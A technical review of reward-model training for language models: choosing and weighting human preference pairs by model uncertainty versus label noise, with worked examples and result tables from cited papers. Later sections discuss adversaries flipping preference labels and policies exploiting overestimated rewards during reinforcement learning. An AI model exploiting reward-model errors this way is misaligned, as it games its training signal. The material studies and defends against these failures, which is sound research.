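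Houlsby and colleagues tested ways of choosing points to label on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. Choosing by total entropy did poorly because it ignored what the model had already learned about the noise. Choosing by the votes of a committee of models also did poorly, because votes discard confidence. Two models that predict 0.45 and 0.55 produce a tied vote, as do two that predict 0.1 and 0.9, even though the first two predictions barely differ.

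Houlsby and colleagues found that total entropy did as well as mutual information on many of their real datasets, which they take as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. Their preference tasks also came from converted regression datasets rather than from annotators comparing text. Separating annotator noise from model uncertainty should help more with human preferences, but only if the model can estimate both well. Gleave and Irving suspected that choosing pairs of summaries with predictions near 50% favours pairs with noisy labels, which would leave little of the labelling budget for pairs where the uncertainty comes from the model.

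Houlsby and colleagues extend the criterion to comparisons by modeling the difference between two items' scores directly, which turns preference learning into ordinary classification. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) uses mutual information to choose comparisons for a linear reward, citing earlier work in which it consistently outperformed another criterion called volume removal. Separating model uncertainty from label noise can also guide what kind of data to collect. *JUCAL* (2026) recommends collecting more labels when model uncertainty dominates and more input variables per example when label noise does. For preference data, an extra variable might be the annotator's identity.

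### Near ties can be informative

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at a tie, where the label is noisiest, which seems to conflict with this account. It falls from 0.25 at a true score difference of 0 to 0.105 at a difference of 2 and 0.018 at a difference of 4. So one label on a tie carries about as much information as 14 labels on a pair with a difference of 4 and the same leverage.

Several methods rely on the idea that near ties are the informative queries. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) collects more comparisons where the win probability is near 50%, since a pair at 90% needs only a few. Zhao and Jun (2026) start from the same idea in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

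Mutual information agrees with the formula. When the plausible margins lie close together, it is approximately

½ p(1 − p) × variance of the margin.

A near tie scores well if the plausible models give it different margins. The email pair scores 0 because its margin variance is 0. With a higher variance, it could have scored well despite its label noise.

Whether a near tie is informative therefore depends on why the scores are close. Two nearly identical emails have a φ close to 0, so their label gives almost no information about any coefficient. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, exclude this case by assuming that each prompt has responses with sufficiently different features. They note that some directions otherwise can't be learned, however many comparisons annotators make. Training on near ties alone will work badly if most of them are of this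 kind, which may help explain why Wang and colleagues' models trained on such pairs were only about 50% accurate.

Two very different responses can also tie because their advantages cancel. Suppose one answer is more accurate by one unit and the other is friendlier by one unit. An even split among annotators shows that accuracy and friendliness have equal coefficients. With a prior precision of 1 on each coefficient, the first label on this pair provides 0.20 nats of information. After 100 labels, the variance of the difference between the coefficients falls from 2 to 0.04. The variance of their sum is still 2, because a tie shows how the two qualities trade off but not how much annotators care about either.

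If two responses differ in only one feature, the most informative comparison is one in which 92% of annotators choose the better response, not a tie. Suppose the feature's true coefficient is 1, the feature difference is x, and an annotator chooses the better response with probability p. The information about the coefficient is x²p(1 − p), which is 0.20 at x = 1, peaks at 0.44 near x = 2.4, and drops to 0.28 at x = 4 and 0.09 at x = 6. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend comparisons that cover varied features and have moderate reward differences.

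### Discounting the same noise twice

Bradley–Terry training already accounts for the randomness of a near tie. The model gives either label a probability near one half, and the p(1 − p) factor in H measures how much information each label provides. Discounting the pair further because its label is noisy counts the same randomness twice.

How much this costs depends on whether the weight uses the label. Take a weight that depends only on the pair, such as one that falls as the prediction approaches 50%. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the estimate still converges on the right answer with enough data, but more slowly. For a single coefficient, with Iᵢ as the information in label i, the variance of the weighted estimate in a large dataset is

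Σ wᵢ²Iᵢ / (Σ wᵢIᵢ)².

When labels are equally informative, the estimate is most precise if they all get the same weight. Suppose half of 1,000 such labels get a weight of 0.2 and the rest get 1. The estimate is then only as precise as one from 692 equally weighted labels.

A weight that depends on the label also changes the fitted reward difference. At a true difference of 1, 27% of labels favour the worse response. If those labels get a weight of 0.2 because they contradict the model, the weighted share for the better response rises from 73% to 93%, and the fitted difference becomes 1 + log 5, or about 2.6.

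### How flips reduce the information

Errors that Bradley–Terry does not predict are a better reason for a discount. Let q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) again be the observed preference probability at a flip rate of ε. A small change in the margin now changes the observed probability by only (1 − 2ε)p(1 − p) per unit. The information in one label about the margin becomes

(1 − 2ε)² [p(1 − p)]² / [q(1 − q)].

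Without flips this reduces to p(1 − p).

| True score difference | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.115 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |

When 10% of labels are flipped, a label on a tied pair keeps 64% of its information, while a label on a pair with a reward difference of 4 keeps only 11%. Annotators prefer the lower-reward response in the second pair only 1.8% of the time, so most labels favoring it are flips, and their frequency is weak evidence of the size of the difference.

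A constant flip rate therefore justifies less weight on clear pairs, not on near ties. *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities* (2016) points out that the constant-flip model, which Copas introduced in 1988, automatically gives less weight to cases with larger predicted margins. A loss that includes the correct flip rate needs no separate weight. If the loss doesn't include it, the model is wrong about how the labels were generated, as *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification* (2021) observes for ordinary logistic regression on imperfect manual labels.

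Rare pairs also keep most of their advantage when some labels are flipped. If 10% of all labels in the email and Faroese example are flips, and the model allows for them, the precision falls from 101 to 65 for email and from 3 to 2.28 for Faroese. The next email label still gives 0.0012 nats, and the next Faroese label gives 0.034. Even if only the Faroese labels contained flips, the flip rate would have to reach about 45% before one of them gave as little information as an email label.

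An annotator who can't read Faroese and labels a Faroese pair at random has a flip rate of 50%, so the label carries no information, regardless of its leverage. This noise comes from the annotator, and the reward model would be just as uncertain about the pair if a fluent reader had labeled it.

### Information that matters for the final model

Leverage measures information about the reward model's coefficients, including some that hardly affect what a language model will write. Houlsby and colleagues address this by computing information only about the parameters of interest.

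Han and colleagues tie the choice of pairs directly to the quality of the policy, meaning the trained language model's distribution over responses. They study DPO and measure the shortfall in its objective, which is the reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With n labels, and n large enough, the shortfall is at most a constant times

(1/n) tr(I Σ⁻¹).

Here φ is the gradient of the margin, and Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the distribution of pairs sent for labeling. The matrix I measures how strongly a change in each parameter would alter the policy's response probabilities. Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, averaged over a prior, for any method of estimating the policy from those labels. Both results assume that the policy can represent the true preferences and that the chosen pairs cover every direction. Large language models may meet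 these conditions only approximately.

In the email and Faroese example, suppose the email coefficient matters 50 times as much to the policy as the Faroese one, the same ratio as in the training data. One more Faroese label reduces the variance of its coefficient by 0.026, about 1,050 times the reduction of 0.000024 from one more email label. After weighting by importance, the Faroese label still reduces the expected loss about 21 times as much. The email label is the better choice only if its coefficient matters more than about 1,050 times as much.

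The trace criterion also determines how to divide all 408 labels among the features. When each pair involves a single feature, the best number of labels for a feature is proportional to the square root of its importance, so the Faroese verb should get about 51 labels instead of 8.

Zhao and Jun raise a different objection to choosing by leverage. They want to predict which response is better in every pair, so a wide confidence interval for the margin doesn't matter if it lies entirely on one side of zero. A pair with a margin of 5 ± 3 has higher leverage than one with a margin of 0.1 ± 0.5, but only the second pair's preference is unsettled. Their greedy rule subtracts the absolute value of the estimated margin from the interval's half-width and picks the pair with the largest difference. The difference is −2 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second.

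They prove that the difference can be large. Suppose there are d separate features. The last has a small coefficient δ, and the rest have a coefficient of 1. Up to constants and logarithms, choosing the widest interval takes d/δ² labels to get every preference right, and the greedy rule takes d + 1/δ². With 100 features and δ = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200.

However, under this aim, every wrong prediction counts equally. The greedy rule uses about half of those 200 labels on a pair whose responses differ by only 0.1 in reward, so choosing the worse one would lose little reward. Zhao and Jun do not establish how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it.

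Outliers also have high leverage. Suppose a software error turns one response in a training pair into a string of meaningless symbols. No other pair has similar features, so φᵀH⁻¹φ is large and the formula assigns the label a high value. But the label mostly teaches the model about strings of symbols, which the final policy should rarely produce. Leverage also grows with the square of φ, so tripling every feature difference multiplies the leverage by nine. A wrong label on such a pair does more damage to the model because the pair has high leverage.

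### Choosing a pair and weighting its label

High information is a reason to collect a label, but it doesn't by itself justify giving that label a high weight. A weight of 5 counts the label as if five annotators had independently given the same answer, when only one did.

The table below illustrates the difference for the 8 Faroese labels, using the same tangent approximation and a true coefficient of 1. The expected squared error includes both the estimate's average shortfall and its random variation between sets of 8 labels.

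| Weight on the 8 labels | Average estimate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.42 |

A weight of 5 brings the average estimate closer to the true coefficient of 1, but individual estimates vary so much that the expected error is higher than at a weight of 1. A weight of 0.2 makes the estimates steadier but much too small. Because there are few labels, the prior already pulls the estimate towards 0, and the low weight repeats that correction. The low weight would help only if the true coefficient were below about 0.67 in absolute value, in which case the prior was too loose to begin with.

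Selection can also go wrong when it takes existing labels into account. The informative vector machine, an earlier method that Houlsby and colleagues tested, was designed to pick a useful subset of labeled data. In the noisy block, it tended to pick points with the same label. This quickly reduced the model's calculated uncertainty, but only because the method had left out the conflicting labels.

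Choosing which pairs to label and weighting their labels can require opposite treatment of the same pair, even within one algorithm. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses two actions to compare while an adversary may flip some of the labels. The algorithm adds a bonus for high-leverage pairs when it chooses what to compare. Once the label arrives, it gives the same pair a lower weight if the leverage exceeds a threshold, which limits the effect of any single flipped label.

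## Experiments that seek out or up-weight uncertain pairs

The information-gain formula implies that labels on uncertain pairs carry more information, so a reward model should learn faster when annotators label those pairs first. Experiments on language models give this prediction mixed support. Few of them test whether uncertain pairs that are already labeled should get a higher weight.

### A null result on human labels

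Gleave and Irving fine-tuned reward models with 417 million parameters on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They hid the labels of 92,858 comparisons and revealed only 4,096 for each selection method. At each step, the method chose one of 16 randomly drawn pairs. One method chose the pair with the prediction closest to 50%, and another chose the pair on which an ensemble's predicted probabilities varied most. A third picked an ensemble member at random and chose the pair for which that member predicted the highest reward. Over five runs, no method significantly outperformed random choice.

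Gleave and Irving considered three explanations. The ensemble's variance might estimate model uncertainty poorly, choosing the most uncertain pair might be a poor rule, or the pairs might all be about equally informative. To test the first, they trained a separate reward model on all the human labels, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and drew new labels from them. This made the label noise known exactly, so they could measure how far an ensemble's prediction was from the true probability on each pair. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and this error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. They concluded that poor uncertainty estimates were largely to blame, partly because choosing by variance had worked for Christiano and colleagues on simulated robots and Atari games.

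A correlation of 0.36 is weaker evidence of a poor uncertainty estimate than it seems, because even a perfect estimate gives only the typical size of an error, not its actual size on a particular pair. Suppose errors in the margin are normally distributed, and an ensemble's standard deviation is exactly right for every pair but varies by about 40% from pair to pair. The rank correlation between the standard deviation and the size of the error would then be only about one third. But if each pair is judged on its own, the most uncertain of 16 pairs would carry nearly three times as much information as an average pair. The low correlation therefore does not by itself explain why selection failed.

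The experiment also left little room for improvement. When trained on all 92,858 labels, the same model agreed with only 61.8% of the test labels, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Near-copies among the uncertain pairs

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) returned to the same summaries with a much larger language model. They kept its 7 billion parameters fixed and trained an ensemble of small networks on its embeddings. On the Reddit data, choosing batches of pairs by mutual information was again no better than choosing them at random. Models with 70 billion and 140 billion parameters gave the same result, so model size was probably not the main problem.

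Melo and colleagues blame redundancy. The pool contains only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so each appears in six or seven pairs on average. A reward model that is unsure about one pair is often unsure about others with the same prompt. Mutual information scores each pair as if it were the next one to be labeled, so the highest-scoring pairs in a batch can be near-copies. In these experiments, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct.

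The information-gain formula shows how much information is lost by labeling near-copies of the same pair. If predictions are close to 50%, one label on a pair with leverage 2 gives 0.20 nats. Ten labels on near-copies of that pair give 0.90 nats in total, because each label reduces what the next can add. Ten labels on unrelated pairs with leverage of only 0.8 each give 0.91 nats.

Melo and colleagues therefore add a term to the mutual information that favours prompts unlike those already chosen:

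log D(x) − ψ(n + 1)/d.

Here D(x) is twice the distance from prompt x to its k-th nearest neighbour in the whole dataset, n is the number of chosen prompts within D(x)/2 of x, and d is the dimension of the embeddings. The function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm. The method updates n after every choice, so picking one prompt lowers the scores of its neighbours even though the method doesn't retrain the reward models until the batch is complete.

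This method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict the Reddit test labels equally well, and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data. Selecting pairs by mutual information alone also outperformed random selection on the news summaries. Melo and colleagues' ablations indicate that both terms contributed to the gains.

These results suggest that the main fault in the earlier experiments was the selection rule. Selecting pairs for their information can work, but the information in a batch is not the sum of what each pair would provide alone. The diversity term can also favour nonsensical prompts that are far from everything else, and these outliers have high leverage.

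### Choosing responses during training

A developer can also choose which responses to compare while the language model is still training. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) reports high performance with far fewer queries when a reward model's uncertainty estimates guide that choice. The best method was double Thompson sampling, which chooses each response by drawing a plausible reward model at random and taking the response it scores highest. This favours responses that might be very good, not just uncertain ones, so the reduction in queries cannot be attributed entirely to information about the reward model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) applies a related approach to a reward model with about nine billion parameters.

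*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) found that its selection method had no consistent advantage over random selection in online DPO, where the language model trains on comparisons of its own new responses. The tests used models with up to 7 billion parameters, and the selection method took about 20 times as long per update. But the result is weak evidence about model uncertainty. The method first picks prompts on which the language model's output has high entropy, then picks the pairs with the largest implicit-reward margins. High entropy may only mean that a prompt has many good answers, and a large margin means that the model already strongly favours one response.

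Selecting pairs well may also be harder when the labels come from humans than when they are synthetic. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) mainly tests active methods on simulated control tasks in which the label always favours the trajectory with the higher reward. In a further test with crowd-sourced human labels, none of the active methods outperformed its random counterpart. According to the paper, this is probably because the annotators' preferences differed in ways the reward models could not represent.

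### AERO: disagreement for routing, entropy for filtering

In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) try to use both kinds of uncertainty. Their method sends prompts with high ensemble disagreement to a labeler and removes pairs that appear to have high label noise.

1. The language model writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts.
2. Each of 20 reward-model heads votes for the response it scores highest. If v_j is the share of votes for response j, the vote entropy is −Σ v_j log v_j. This is 0 for a unanimous vote and 0.693 for an even split between two responses.
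3. A threshold, recalculated for each batch, separates the prompts with high vote entropy from the rest.
4. For each high-entropy prompt, one head picked at random supplies its top response. The second response is the one whose margin against the first varies most across the heads. The labeler compares the two.
5. For each remaining prompt, the ensemble supplies the label itself, on the pair where its average prediction is furthest from 50%.

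Before choosing a pair in either of the last two steps, the method excludes every pair on which the heads' mean entropy is above 0.6 nats. A single head's entropy is above that level when its predicted probability is between about 0.29 and 0.71. The language model then trains on all the labels, but the ensemble trains only on the labeler's, so that it isn't trained on its own errors.

Votes don't record how confident each head is, and the entropy filter compensates for this. If the heads split evenly between two almost identical emails, the filter would exclude that pair so that the method could select a more useful comparison.

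The next table compares AERO with SEA, an earlier method that also uses an ensemble to choose responses and supply some of the labels. The win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, and are corrected for response length. The ranges are standard errors over three runs, but the Llama-3-8B results come from one run.

| Language model | SEA win rate | SEA queries | AERO win rate | AERO queries | Reduction in queries |
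|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.23 ± 0.21% | 45,300 | 15.32 ± 0.38% | 31,500 | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.54 ± 0.50% | 45,300 | 11.71 ± 0.43% | 27,300 | 40% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.36% | 27,300 | 44.39% | 18,300 | 33% |

AERO's win rate was clearly higher only for Qwen, but it used far fewer queries every time. Some of that saving comes from letting the ensemble label more pairs. To test whether the choice of prompts mattered, Singhal and colleagues sent the labeler the same share of prompts, chosen at random. The version guided by disagreement had a higher average win rate at every query count the two versions shared, and did better overall in all three paired runs. This is good evidence that disagreement identified prompts worth labeling.

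Most of those queries may still have been unnecessary. A single run that sent the labeler only the 15% of prompts with the highest vote entropy used 10,400 queries and reached a final win rate of 66.2% against the initial model. The standard version used about 27,000 queries and reached 63.8% to 64.6%. Either most of the useful information was in the few most uncertain prompts, or the win rate depended little on the labeler. A run that chose 15% of prompts at random would help distinguish these explanations.

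### What the entropy filter removed

Removing the filter made little difference to the win rate, which stayed close to the standard version's for most of training and fell slightly behind in the second half. The standard version also trained on about 5.5% fewer pairs, so the filter may make training slightly more efficient.

This does not show that the filter detects noisy labels, because the experiments had none. The labeler was a reward model that always chose the response it scored higher, so even two responses with nearly equal scores would get the same label every time. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not capture the randomness of human feedback.

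The filter can also fail to distinguish a pair the heads have not learned to predict from a tie. If 20 untrained heads all predict 0.5 for the Faroese translations, their mean entropy is 0.693, the same as for the two email drafts, so the filter excludes both pairs. It would also exclude a pair for which half of the heads predict 0.3 and half predict 0.7, since their mean entropy is 0.611. It would keep the Faroese pair only if the heads already made strong opposing predictions, such as 0.1 and 0.9.

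Singhal and colleagues guard against this with a burn-in. For the first eight rounds, the labeler handles all 1,024 prompts and the filter is off. The filter removes many more pairs at first, then settles at 5 to 10 per round by about round 30. Singhal and colleagues attribute the early peak partly to heads that have not yet learned to separate the responses. To that extent, the early exclusions reflect model uncertainty, which more labels then reduced. A burn-in helps only with subjects that occur in it, so pairs in a language that first appears in round 200 could still look like ties.

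Low disagreement was not a reliable sign of a correct label either. Singhal and colleagues had the labeler check 6,381 of the ensemble's own labels, each for the pair the ensemble was most confident about for that prompt. The labeler agreed with only 76.4% of them.

### Selecting solutions for process reward models

A process reward model predicts whether each step of a solution is correct, instead of comparing two complete responses. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one on solutions to math problems, using an ensemble of heads on a 7-billion-parameter language model. They kept a solution if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average confidence was below 95% or the standard deviation across heads was above 0.005. A stronger language model, QwQ-32B, supplied the labels.

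With a pool of 100,000 solutions, this method needed only half of the labels to match the result of training on the whole pool. Its F1 score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, was 0.673, which was 3.3 points higher than random selection with the same number of labels. Duan and colleagues chose the two thresholds by comparing 12 combinations on the same benchmark, which may exaggerate the advantage, but most of the other combinations also outperformed random selection.

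Using both criteria worked better than using either alone. Duan and colleagues call them aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but an average prediction near 50% can result from either label noise or model uncertainty. On math problems, the cause is probably mostly model uncertainty, since a step is usually either right or wrong. The low-confidence criterion can then find steps where all the heads predict close to 50%, which the disagreement criterion would miss. On human preferences, the low-confidence criterion would also select many pairs that are nearly tied.

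In a larger experiment, Duan and colleagues applied the thresholds to more than a million solutions and kept 563,030. Training on 256,000 random solutions from the kept set gave better results than training on 256,000 from the full collection, so the quality of the collection alone can't explain the gain.

### DORM: a higher weight for uncertainty, a lower one for conflict

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, apply the argument to weights. They train a reward model to predict numerical ratings, and start from the weight

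w⁰ = exp(u − γq).

The uncertainty u is the variance of the model's predictions across several dropout passes. The conflict q is the distance between the recorded rating and the average prediction, divided by the range of the predictions. The parameter γ sets how strongly conflict counts. The weighting is meant to emphasize examples the model is uncertain about while reducing the influence of bad labels.

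A second stage adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small, high-quality validation set, with a penalty for moving away from w⁰:

validation loss + β Σ (w_i − w_i⁰)².

An example gains weight if training on it more strongly would improve predictions on the validation set. Zhang and colleagues tested the two stages separately on RewardBench, using a 12-billion-parameter model, 50,000 training examples and 3,500 validation examples. The versions without the second stage were also trained on the validation examples.

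| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 85.3% |
| Starting weights only | 86.4% |
| Validation stage only | 89.1% |
| Both | 90.2% |

The starting weights add 1.1 percentage points with or without the validation stage, while the validation stage adds 3.8. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much these figures vary between runs. They also did not test u and q separately, so the 1.1 points could come from emphasizing uncertainty, from discounting conflict or from both.

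The conflict term could again confuse wrong labels with unfamiliar pairs, but dividing by the range of the predictions reduces this risk. Suppose the correct rating is 4, γ is 1, and the model predicts 1, 2 and 3 on three dropout passes. Then u is 0.67, q is 1 and the weight is 0.72. If the predictions are instead 1.8, 2 and 2.2, u falls to 0.03, q rises to 5 and the weight is 0.007. The same average error therefore lowers the weight much less when the predictions vary more. However, a model's predictions for an unfamiliar Faroese response can be consistent but wrong. Dropout would then show little uncertainty, and the formula would give a correct rating almost no weight.

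Zhang and colleagues tried to show that the formula separates hard examples from noisy ones. They took 1,000 "hard" examples in which the two responses had similar human scores, and made 1,000 "noisy" ones by adding random errors to ratings. The hard examples had an average u of 0.23 and an average q of 0.34, while the noisy ones had averages of 0.14 and 0.62. With γ = 1, those averages give a weight of 0.90 for the hard examples and 0.62 for the noisy ones. The conflict term, q, accounts for about three quarters of the difference between the logarithms of these weights.

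The hard examples are near ties, though, not examples from subjects with little training data. Since u does not depend on the held-out rating, adding an error to that rating cannot change u. The difference in u therefore suggests that predictions under dropout vary more on near ties than on the other examples, which is a reason to doubt that u measures only model uncertainty.

The experiments also cannot show how well the formula works for individual pairs, because Zhang and colleagues assigned weights to whole datasets to save computation. A rare Faroese pair therefore gets the same weight as every other pair in its dataset. As training progressed, the average weight of HelpSteer2 rose from 0.26 to 0.32, while that of OffsetBias, a dataset meant to reduce common biases in judge models, fell from 0.16 to 0.06.

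The same limitation affects their test with flipped labels. On a smaller model, DORM's lead over equal weights grew from 2.7 points with no added flips to 3.6 when 10,000 of the 50,000 training labels were flipped. DORM weights whole datasets, so it cannot separately weight flipped pairs scattered at random within them, and most of this lead probably comes from how it uses its clean validation data.

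### Weighting when every pair already has a label

The experiments by Gleave and Irving, Melo and colleagues, and Singhal and colleagues all change which labels the model receives, so they do not test the weights given to preference pairs.

DORM's comparison of starting weights with equal weights holds the labels fixed but doesn't separate uncertainty from conflict. Duan and colleagues' pool experiment comes closer to testing uncertainty alone. Their method ended up training on 62.5% of the pool, in effect giving the confident solutions a weight of 0, and scored 0.680, slightly higher than training on the whole pool. Discarding confident examples therefore did no visible harm, at least where labels have little noise. Uncertainty-penalized DPO also used fixed labels, and its best-scoring variant strengthened the initial updates on uncertain pairs, though a change in the effective β could explain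 that result.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) separate weighting from selection most clearly, in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They trained a reward model with 500 million parameters on 155,577 human preference pairs, and learned the weights by calculating how a small change in each one would affect the loss on a target set of science, math and coding comparisons. Training on every pair with these weights gave a loss of 0.578 on separate test comparisons, compared with 0.619 for the best method that kept only a subset of the pairs and weighted them equally.

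This shows that weighting pairs can get more out of a fixed set of labels than discarding pairs does, but Driss and colleagues' weights measure usefulness for a target subject, not uncertainty. They could still help test the information argument. If correct labels on uncertain pairs are the most useful, then among pairs whose labels experts have verified, the learned weights should rise with ensemble disagreement.

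## When giving uncertain pairs less weight is justified

The information argument depends on every label being an honest report from a person, which isn't the case if someone flips labels on purpose or the reward model generates them. The reward model's uncertainty also calls for more caution once a language model is trained to maximize the reward, because training tends to find responses that the reward model overrates.

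### Labels that an adversary may flip

Di and colleagues study a learner that compares two actions in each of T rounds. An adversary sees the pair and the true label before deciding whether to flip the label, and can flip at most C labels in total. The score is linear in known features, and φ is again the difference between the two actions' features.

Flipping a label does the most damage when the pair has high leverage. For the reward model with 400 labels on polite email closings and 8 on a Faroese verb, flipping the next label changes the fitted margin by 0.01 if the label is for an email closing and by 0.31 if it is for the Faroese verb. An adversary who could flip only a few labels would therefore choose the Faroese ones.

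Di and colleagues limit this damage with the weight

w = min{1, α / ‖φ‖}, where ‖φ‖ = √(φᵀV⁻¹φ) and V = λI + κ Σ wᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ.

The sum is over the earlier pairs. κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score differences into probabilities, and for the logistic function it is at most 0.25. V is a weighted version of H with κ in place of p(1 − p), so ‖φ‖ is roughly the square root of the leverage.

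A flip shifts the estimated coefficients by about wV⁻¹φ. In the norm that V defines, this shift has size w‖φ‖, and w is chosen to keep it at or below α. All C flips can therefore shift the estimate by at most about αC. Di and colleagues set α = √d/(C√κ), where d is the number of features, which makes this bound about √(d/κ). Ordinary randomness in the labels already causes an error of that size, up to a logarithmic factor.

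This argument does not imply that a label on an uncertain pair is likely to be wrong. Di and colleagues motivate the weight by saying that uncertainty "harms the credibility of the data", but their proof relies only on the cap. A flipped label and an honest label on the same pair get the same weight, so the protection reduces the influence of honest labels on uncertain pairs even if the adversary does nothing.

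To see the drawback, suppose a developer wants protection against 20 flipped labels in the email and Faroese example. With d = 2 and κ = 0.25, α is 0.14. The 8 Faroese labels get weights between 0.14 and 0.16, and together count as much as 1.2 labels at full weight. The email weights start equally low but reach 1 after about 340 labels.

If both true coefficients are 1 and all the labels are honest, the tangent approximation gives average estimates of 0.98 for the email coefficient and 0.23 for the Faroese coefficient. At full weight, the Faroese estimate would be 0.67. If the adversary flips all 8 Faroese labels, the estimate is −0.23 with the reduced weights and −0.67 at full weight. The reduced weights therefore decrease the error by 0.44 in the worst case and increase it by 0.44 when the Faroese labels are honest.

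As C approaches 0, α grows without limit and every weight approaches 1. In this analysis, the randomness that Bradley–Terry predicts does not justify giving any pair less weight.

### Few flips, and more labels to come

The guarantee concerns regret, the total reward that the learner loses by not choosing the best action for both places in every round. With high probability, and ignoring logarithms, the regret is at most of order

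d√T/κ + dC/κ.

Di and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least this order on some problem. To establish the second term, they make one of d actions better than the rest and let the adversary randomize the first C comparisons involving that action. The learner must compare a typical action about C times before it can recognize the good one, which wastes about dC rounds.

The learner has to assume a limit on the number of flips in advance. If the true number is higher, the guarantee weakens to regret proportional to T, which is no better than choosing at random. Assuming a limit of √T barely weakens the guarantee, because the second term of the regret bound is then no larger than the first. Di and colleagues cite a proof that algorithms facing such an adversary can protect against more flips only by performing worse when there are none.

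With 20,000 pairs, √T is 141, or 0.7% of the labels, and ordinary annotation errors are usually far more common. At a flip rate of 20%, C is 4,000 and the bound's second term is at least 0.8dT. The learner can lose at most 4 per round in this setting, or 4T in total, so with more than five features the bound exceeds that maximum even before constants are included. The weight therefore suits a small number of targeted flips. For random flips at a steady rate, a loss that includes the flip rate is a better choice.

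The algorithm's bonus for comparing high-leverage pairs helps make up for their low weights. If each Faroese label counts for about a sixth of a label, the learner can collect more of them. With a fixed dataset it can't, so the 8 Faroese labels still count as 1.2 at the end of training, and the regret bound does not apply.

Di and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulations with 5 features, 32 actions, 2,000 rounds and 45 flipped labels. The adversary flipped the first 45 labels in one attack and random labels in another. In the third, it flipped only labels that agreed with the true preference, and in the fourth, it made one inferior action win every comparison. The algorithm performed well against all four attacks, although Di and colleagues tuned the competing methods separately for each one. One competitor chose pairs by the same rule but did not use the weights, which probably explains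 its higher regret. The simulations did not involve language models or human annotators.

### Errors that the policy seeks out

Reinforcement learning trains the language model, or policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly, which favors responses whose reward is overestimated. If 16 responses have the same true reward and the reward model's errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the highest score will exceed the true reward by 1.77 on average. A response with a more uncertain reward is more likely to be greatly overestimated, and so to get the highest score.

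The usual remedy is to train the reward model on every human label at full weight, then treat uncertain rewards pessimistically during policy optimization. This reduces the effect of uncertain scores on the policy without reducing any human judgment's influence on those scores.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how much ten reward models disagreed on test pairs from RewardBench. The models are separate heads on one frozen language model, so the disagreement probably understates their uncertainty. The scores are on a scale from 1 to 20.

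| Test set | Mean variance of the preferred response's score | Mean variance of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the errors in two responses' scores were independent and equally large, the margin between the scores would have twice the variance of one score. On reasoning pairs, it has only about 2% of one score's variance, so nearly all of the disagreement there comes from offsets that shift both scores together. These offsets cancel in the margin but would distort a penalty based on single scores.

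### Dividing the reward by its variance

Banerjee and colleagues define the risk of a policy update as the probability that the new policy's true expected reward is no higher than the reference model's. They prove that, for small updates and normally distributed reward errors, the least risky way to limit the update is to penalize changes according to the covariance of those errors. In practice they ignore the covariances and replace each reward R with

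(R − c) / σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the response's score across the ensemble and c is the average reward, weighted by 1/σ². The full covariance would cancel shifts that all responses to a prompt share, but the simplified version does not.

For two responses to one prompt, the formula gives ±(R₁ − R₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂²). The response with the higher estimated reward gains probability, and the variances affect only how much it gains. With three or more responses, the variances also affect which responses gain probability.

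Subtracting a multiple of σ² lowers the probability of a response with an average reward and a high variance, while division leaves it almost unchanged. In simulations with 50 or 100 possible responses, the risk was 16% to 19% with an ordinary update, 6% or 7% with division, and 29% to 33% after subtracting the full variance.

Banerjee and colleagues then trained language models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward came from one head of a 20-head ensemble and the variance from the other 19. A separate reward model trained on human preferences served as the true reward. The table gives the share of runs that ended no better than the reference model. The limit is on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from that model.

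| Policy | Reward | Limit 0.5 | Limit 2 | Limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Unchanged | 15.5% | 20.2% | 37.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Minus 0.1σ² | 15.7% | 20.3% | 37.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Divided by σ² | 14.8% | 18.7% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unchanged | 27.7% | 47.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Minus 0.1σ² | 26.7% | 46.2% | 62.3% |
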